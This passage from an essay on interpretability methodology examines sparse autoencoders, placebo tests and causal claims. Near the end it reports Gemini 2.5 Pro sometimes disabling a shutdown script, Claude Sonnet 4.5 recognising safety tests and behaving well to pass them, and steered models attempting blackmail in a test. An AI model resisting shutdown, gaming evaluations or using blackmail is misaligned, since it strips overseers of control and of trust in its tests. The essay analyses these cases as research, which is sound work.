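One possible reason is that text is already sparse. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same code. An autoencoder trained on Wx could satisfy every condition of a uniqueness theorem and recover the correct dictionary, but that dictionary would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they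 leave open which explanation matters more.

The dispute that followed was mostly about how much this result shows about trained networks. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion, several commenters attributed the result to the scoring. Autoencoders trained on random networks find many features that respond to a single word, and a description like "active on the word *file*" is easy to write and check. One commenter recalled that Anthropic had run a similar control on a one-layer model in 2023, and that its researchers could make little sense of the random network's features beyond the single-word ones.

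Heap and colleagues' data support this explanation. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and found that the spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. They also say that autoencoders may still find more in trained networks than in random ones. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the current title identifies the metrics as the problem. The two sides therefore agree that an average description score cannot show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

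Some methods do better on this test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the raw dimensions of activations. None of its 175 candidate features reached the threshold for discovery in random versions of two models, and 11 did in a random version of a third. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing networks in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the input, so a random network has less sparsity to pass on from the input.

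Other methods, including causal abstraction with nonlinear maps, have also given misleading results on random networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues compare these results to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

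The comparison is not exact, because a random network contains information about its input, while the salmon's brain contained none about the photographs. A probe can find that information without any statistical error, but it is a mistake to assume that training put it there.

Méloux and colleagues propose a test for this. A researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculates

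p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) ÷ (B + 1).

They compared probes for three kinds of information with probes on 20 random copies of the model each time. Every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable, and the size of the effect fell substantially. For the locations of places, the final layers of Pythia-160M did clearly better than random copies that had kept the trained embeddings.

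With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer can pass at the usual 5 per cent level only by beating every copy. The failure on sentiment is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, especially as its later layers were pulling ahead of the random ones. Testing 12 layers also creates a multiple-comparisons problem, as with the salmon, and the simplest correction would require at least 239 random copies. Méloux and colleagues describe removing such false discoveries as "a very low bar".

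The choice of placebo determines what the test can detect. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physical equations, uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as placebos. It rejects the common placebo of shuffling a concept's values across positions, because shuffling destroys their smoothness and any smooth concept then passes the test easily. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two placebos for directions that a researcher adds to activations. One is a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which shows whether the fitting procedure alone can produce the effect. The other is a random direction with the same statistical spread as real activations, which shows whether almost any typical direction would produce it.

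Passing a placebo test makes it more likely that a finding depends on training, but it doesn't identify a set of features. If a dictionary from a trained network reconstructs better than its random counterparts, so does every invertible mixture of that dictionary.

### One invented claim with fewer restrictions

In this invented example, a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder with an L0 of 50 on one layer of a chat model and finds a feature that is active when the user seems to be a child. Adding one unit of its direction on 500 test prompts lowers the reading level of the model's answers by 3 school grades. At an L0 of 200, the feature splits into "child" and "informal writing". Adding these separately lowers the reading level by 2 grades and 1 grade, respectively. A linear probe on the layer identifies children with 90 per cent accuracy, and the best of 99 random networks reaches 84 per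 cent, so p is 0.01.

She claims that the original direction represents "the user is a child" and that raising it by one unit lowers the reading level by 3 grades. In each row of the table, she drops one more restriction, in addition to those dropped in the rows above.

| Restriction given up | What she can still conclude |
|---|---|
| None | One direction represents "the user is a child", and one unit of it lowers the reading level by 3 grades |
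| The edit changes only this concept (other concepts may now account for up to 1 grade) | The same direction represents the concept, which accounts for 2 to 3 grades |
| The correct L0 is 50 (it may now be as high as 200) | The concept lies somewhere in the plane of the two later features and accounts for 1 to 3 grades |
| Other concepts account for at most 1 grade | The concept lies in that plane, but its effect could be zero or have the opposite sign |
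| Features are sparse and linear | The layer contains information about whether the user is a child, but no particular direction represents it |
| Other prompts resemble the test prompts | On the 500 test prompts, adding the vector lowered the reading level by 3 grades |

The third row combines two ranges. At an L0 of 50, the concept accounts for 2 to 3 grades. At an L0 of 200, it accounts for 1 to 2, because up to 1 of the "child" feature's 2 grades may come from other concepts. The researcher could narrow the range by measuring how much each edit changes the formality of the answers. The comparison with random networks supports the fifth row's conclusion that the layer contains the information, and suggests that training made the information easier to read. The comparison does not help with the direction or the size of the effect.

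## Whether claims about representation need a unique answer

The researcher with the chat model can still say that adding the vector lowered the reading level on her 500 prompts, however many restrictions she drops. Some interpretability researchers think such results are enough to work with, and that nobody needs to settle which direction represents the user's age. Others reply that papers keep claiming more than this and should have to state what the extra claim assumes. A third view is that several descriptions of a network can be true together, so it is a mistake to ask for a single one.

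### A rule for stating assumptions

Lin and Liu want conferences to adopt a disclosure rule for interpretability papers. A paper would have to:

- say in its abstract whether it claims a cause or only an association
- name the identification strategy behind any causal claim
- list its identifying assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one
- test each main assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it fails, or say what finding would count against it
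- discuss what would be left of the conclusions if the assumptions were false.

They apply the rule to Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. Wang and colleagues would have had to state that the circuit includes every route by which GPT-2 finds the name, that patching does not activate dormant routes, and that the chosen output measure captures the behaviour. Readers could then have seen which later results mattered. In 2026, researchers found two nearly separate circuits for this task, which counts against the first assumption. The dispute over the MLP direction concerns the second.

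The evidence that the field needs such a rule is weaker than the argument for it. Besides the ten papers they read, Lin and Liu had two people code 30 papers. None of the 30 had a section on identifying assumptions, and between 19 and 26 offered a validation score in place of such assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the count of zero is almost no evidence about the papers themselves. The coders also agreed on only 57 per cent of papers when judging how far each one disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu think this disagreement supports their case because clear statements would be easy to code, which might be true if the coders had read the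 papers.

Their descriptions of individual papers also need checking. They say that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, attributed behaviour to individual features in GPT-2 and assumed that those features could not be divided further. But the paper studies a one-layer transformer its researchers trained, and it describes at length how features split as the dictionary grows. It takes an "agnostic position" on whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. The researchers also doubt that the "correct number of features" is always a meaningful question.

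Lin and Liu's claim that the paper by Bricken and colleagues contains no test that could have counted against its assumptions is hard to defend. Bricken and colleagues warn that a dictionary learned from activations might describe the training text and have nothing to do with how the network works, so they tested what features do. One feature was active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the places where the feature was active. Removing the feature made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. A second network, trained from a different random seed, had a feature whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91. Across all the features in the main dictionary, the median correlation with the best match in the second network was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the networks' neurons.

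None of this shows that the dictionary is the only correct one. Both dictionaries came from the same training method, which Bricken and colleagues concede might itself produce the shared features in some consistent way. But their main claim, that the features are easier to interpret than neurons, can be true even if the dictionary isn't unique.

Lin and Liu criticize Wang and colleagues' paper for never engaging with Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, but by Lin and Liu's own account, Makelov and colleagues raised that concern a year after the paper appeared.

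These mistakes weaken the audit more than they weaken the rule. A causal conclusion depends on its assumptions no matter how well other papers in the field disclose theirs.

### Words that claim too much

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make a related complaint about wording, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung covers associations, which a probe can show, and the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, which patching can show. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular edit would have made a model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

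They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the rung of each claim's wording with the rung of its method. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent were worded on a higher rung than their method. Most of these were one rung too high, typically where researchers described patching results as "the circuit" for a task. The rest, 12.4 per cent of all the claims, were two rungs too high, as when researchers train a probe and conclude that the model "encodes" something. The rate was about 53 per cent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason.

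Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the main set of labels with some human supervision, and seven language models then repeated the labelling from fixed instructions. The rates of overstatement they found ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, so the main figure depends heavily on which model assigns the labels. That figure falls to 47 per cent if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as claims of uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues say that the survey measures how readers could interpret the wording and isn't evidence that the underlying results are unreliable.

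The survey's instructions also conflict with Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors. The instructions put "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A paper that used a probe and wrote "encodes" would therefore pass the checklist, but the survey would count it as overstating its evidence by two rungs. If people who study the problem can't settle on a meaning for the word, many of the papers they coded probably used it in a weaker sense. That is a reason for authors to define the word and for readers not to treat the 53.5 per cent as a rate of false claims.

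### Which question needs one answer

Neither paper says clearly how much of a mechanism a researcher has to identify. McCormick (2026) gives a useful answer in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, although he writes about using machine learning in science, not about the inside of networks. He asks researchers to identify only the answer to a stated question, such as what an intervention would do. Evidence can settle that question and leave the rest of the mechanism open, just as the weather in the market example identified demand but not supply.

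His example is Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow peas with plants that had wrinkled green ones, then crossed the hybrid offspring with each other. On average, 9 of 16 plants in the next generation had round yellow peas, 3 had round green, 3 had wrinkled yellow and 1 had wrinkled green. Mendel's theory of inherited factors explains these numbers. So does a silly theory in which parents don't matter and each plant is round with probability ¾ and yellow with probability ¾. The share with round yellow peas is then ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, and the other three shares follow similarly. Growing more plants from the same cross could never distinguish the two theories.

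Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant distinguishes the two theories. In Mendel's theory, the hybrid passes on each dominant factor half the time and the other parent never does, so a quarter of the offspring should be round and yellow, or 300 out of 1,200. The other theory still predicts 9/16, which would be 675.

A researcher can forecast the results of more hybrid crosses without choosing between the theories, but forecasting the new cross requires choosing one. McCormick proves that no method that uses only the old data can guarantee a better chance of choosing correctly than a coin toss. He also trained neural networks on simulated peas. As expected, disagreement among the best networks about the new cross fell by more than two-thirds once their data included such crosses.

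McCormick asks researchers to publish a "mechanism card" with each claimed mechanism, stating their assumptions about the mechanism and about how the measurements relate to it, and at least one result that would prove them wrong. If several mechanisms fit the evidence, they should report all of them. He agrees with critics that useful science often proceeds without identifying a mechanism, and objects only when researchers present partial evidence as a discovery. He also regards a preference for simple explanations as an identifying assumption, and the same point applies to the preference for sparse features.

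### Usefulness as the standard

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) starts from a different worry, that researchers can spend years trying to understand networks without knowing whether they are making progress. Neel Nanda and his colleagues had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but were disappointed by the results. They now choose a goal that matters for safety, find a "proxy task" on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. In one kind of proxy task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it.

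The team's main example of what went wrong before is sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately a dictionary of a given sparsity reconstructed activations, but in hindsight could not say what a better score meant. The team had predicted that probes built on sparse features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, and this was mostly false. Results on removing information from models were also poor. The dictionaries did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, including a hidden goal and features that distinguish people and places a model has learned about from those it hasn't. The team now gives sparse autoencoders lower priority and recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

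Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Suppose two lie detectors each catch 95 out of 100 lies in testing. One responds to admissions in the model's written reasoning, such as "I should lie now", and the other to something present in nearly every lie. If only 10 out of 100 lies in real use include an admission, the first detector will catch about 10 and the second about 95. Both sides agree that proxies can mislead in this way, since Google DeepMind gives the first detector as an example.

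They disagree about the remedy. The pragmatists would keep changing the test, for example by adding lies without admissions. Joshi and colleagues would ask for conditions under which the method is guaranteed to find the right variable. Changing the test seems sufficient here, because nobody needs to know what the second detector responds to, only that it keeps working. But new tests can cover only the changes that somebody has thought of, and both sides care about future models, which don't exist yet. An argument about what the detector responds to might cover changes that no test has included.

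We don't yet know whether identification theory can provide such arguments in practice. Joshi and colleagues say that it makes failures predictable, and cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on sparse features failed on unfamiliar data. They attribute the failure to training data that did not determine which features should carry over. But this explanation came after the failure, and they acknowledge that predicting failures in advance remains future work. Probes on perfectly identified features could also fail if the relation between the features and the labels changed, and a probe on a mixture of two features will keep working as long as the two occur together. A probe's success or failure is therefore weak evidence about whether its features are identified.

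The pragmatic standard works less well for explaining why a model did something. In another project by the Google DeepMind team, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a sentence giving shutdown absolute priority. The model then always complied, and they concluded that it had simply been confused.

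The extra sentence can fairly be judged by its usefulness, and the experiment shows convincingly that it fixed the behaviour. It is less clear that the model had been confused. A model that preferred to finish its task but obeyed clear orders would have responded the same way. The difference matters for safety because only this second explanation suggests that the model might resist again when its orders are ambiguous. The written reasoning favours confusion, but relying on it assumes that it reports the model's reasons accurately.

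Imbens replied to Deaton that a partial result can be worth having if the researcher says what it is. The pragmatists could adopt that position without changing what they do.

### Several correct explanations

The pluralists are clearly right about some cases. Bricken and colleagues trained a 512-entry dictionary on their small network and found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a 4,096-entry dictionary, three features covered the same text. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text. Researchers who report one base64 feature and those who report three can both be right, because the first group has described the same behaviour in less detail.

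Other alternatives can't both be right. The larger dictionaries also contained many features for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as "the" in physics. The network may have a separate variable for this, or it may have one variable for "the" and another for physics, which the training method merged because a single entry is sparser, as with French legal documents. Bricken and colleagues explain that features in a one-layer network roughly add their effects on the scores of possible next words. Suppose "the" raises the score of every noun by 1 and physics raises the score of every physics word by 1. The scores of physics nouns then rise by 2, and the network can't raise them by 5 without also raising the scores of other nouns or other physics words further. A single variable for "the" in physics could raise the scores of physics nouns alone. Bricken and colleagues suspect that networks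 do use such combined variables to some extent, because they allow sharper predictions. Whether or not that is correct, the two accounts allow different effects on the output, so calling both valid perspectives would leave the question unanswered.

How much disagreement is harmless also depends on the researcher's goal. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a researcher who only wants to sort inputs into two classes can accept any linear mixing of the variables. For steering, finding the subspace that holds a concept may be enough. Editing a single piece of knowledge may require identifying the individual variable. They present these as starting points and ask which levels of identification are sufficient in practice.

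Under McCormick's standard, the number of surviving explanations doesn't matter if they all give the same answer to the question at hand. If their answers differ, the researcher should report the range or run an experiment that separates the explanations. This requires less than finding the one true description of a network, and it is compatible with most of what pluralists want to say. But it doesn't let a researcher pick one explanation, draw a conclusion that the others contradict, and defend that conclusion by appealing to pluralism.

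### Where the comparison with economics strains

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes researchers' full access to the networks they study. That access should make a disclosure rule more demanding than it is in economics. A researcher who suspects that an edit disturbs a second concept can often measure the disturbance the same day, so the rule should often require her to test her assumption as well as state it.

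Repeatable experiments also change the meaning of Pearl's ladder. Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. But a researcher can test whether a particular edit would have made a model refuse a particular prompt by rerunning the prompt with the edit, although she still has to decide what else to hold fixed. Rerunning the prompt gives her no evidence that the circuit she found is the only one. Joshi and colleagues put uniqueness on the top rung with counterfactual claims, although it is a separate problem.

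The interpretability researcher is worse off in another respect, because nobody has a list of the variables inside a language model, and such a list may not exist. In the market example, demand had a true slope, which economists couldn't work out from the records but could have worked out after a new tax. There may be no such fact about whether a network represents formality and positivity or their sum and difference. If both descriptions predict the same result for every possible edit, the researcher may not be missing anything about the network.

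Lin and Liu ask whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the model's true feature basis, which assumes that the model has one. The uniqueness theorems also assume this, but Lin and Liu's list of assumptions leaves it out. A full disclosure would begin with that assumption, which is probably the hardest one to test. Bricken and colleagues' agnosticism was a reasonable response, and more candid than the audit suggested.

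Finally, interpretability researchers have no equivalent of a draft lottery to justify their assumptions. Choosing edits at random can't support the claim that features are sparse, or that an edit changes only one concept. Governments keep public records of how a draft or a class-size rule worked, but no institution keeps such records of how a network came to encode honesty.

The hidden-goal experiments come closest. The researchers train the goal into the model themselves, so they can check whether a method finds it, much as LaLonde checked econometric methods against a randomised trial. The check is informative only to the extent that planted goals resemble those that arise on their own. The Google DeepMind team holds projects on specially constructed models to a higher standard because such models may have quirks that others lack.

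### What economists mean by "identifies"

Lin and Liu say that economics made it normal to state the assumptions, though it did not end its disputes about identification. Economists' experience suggests some caution about how much stating them achieves.

An economist may say that the draft lottery "identifies" the effect of military service. The lottery does so only in combination with the exclusion restriction and the other assumptions. The short version is convenient, and listeners may know what it leaves out, but it mentions only the lottery, which nobody disputes, and omits the exclusion restriction, which might be false. "Patching identifies the circuit" has the same fault. Nobody disputes that the edit was made, but the phrase leaves out the more doubtful claim that no other route would produce the same result.

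Naming a strategy is also easier than having a good one. Phrases like "identification strategy" became far more common in economics while researchers kept using instruments such as rainfall and whether a country was Egypt, and many of those papers would have met the first two parts of Lin and Liu's rule. Lin and Liu foresee the risk of empty boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for it. The fourth part of the rule is the best protection because it makes authors say what result would count against an assumption, so other people can look for that result. Conferences would probably get most of the benefit by adopting only that part.

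### Steering a model that recognises tests

In a 2025 safety audit before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0 per cent. According to the Google DeepMind team, the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector, a direction in the model's activation space, for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

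Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, uses the case to argue for simple methods with a practical pay-off. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector, and nobody needed a full account of what was happening inside the model. The case is a good advertisement for that approach. It also supports several conclusions of very different strength:

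| Conclusion | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The steered model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of these tests | The scoring was accurate |
| The score of 0 hid misbehaviour that the model would show if it did not suspect a test | The vector raised the rate by reducing suspicion, and not in some other way |
| The model would misbehave in about 8 per cent of similar situations in real use | In addition, the vector removed all suspicion, and the tests resemble real use |
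| The vector is the model's representation of being tested | No other vector fits the evidence equally well |

The second row is an exclusion restriction. Besides making the model less suspicious, subtracting the vector might have made it more reckless or worse at judging situations. The Google DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty of such work. For the third row, the estimate could be too high or too low. Suppose that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. The figure of 8 per cent then fits two different cases. If the vector removed suspicion in only half the tests and had no side effects, the rate among those tests was 16 per cent. If the vector removed all suspicion but half the misbehaviour was a side effect, the rate without side effects would have been 4 per cent.

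Lindsey's team also found that several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but only some of them led it to attempt blackmail in a test designed to tempt it. Perhaps the vectors that did not lead to blackmail only stopped the model from voicing its suspicion. Or perhaps they removed the suspicion, and the others caused the blackmail as a side effect. Researchers can't tell which from the model's silence. Nor can they settle it by preferring the vector that produces the most blackmail, because they would then be choosing the method by its result, which Leamer criticised economists for doing in 1983. The Google DeepMind team also warns against this, and says that researchers should choose a vector for how well it suppresses awareness, without considering the rate of misbehaviour.

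Anthropic could conclude that a score of 0 was not reassuring without relying on the fourth row. Any vector that reduced the model's suspicion and did nothing else would have been enough, and there may be many such vectors. To rely on the second row, the auditors needed evidence about side effects. This could have come from steering with vectors of the same size that are unrelated to testing, or from checking that the steered model still behaved normally on ordinary tasks.
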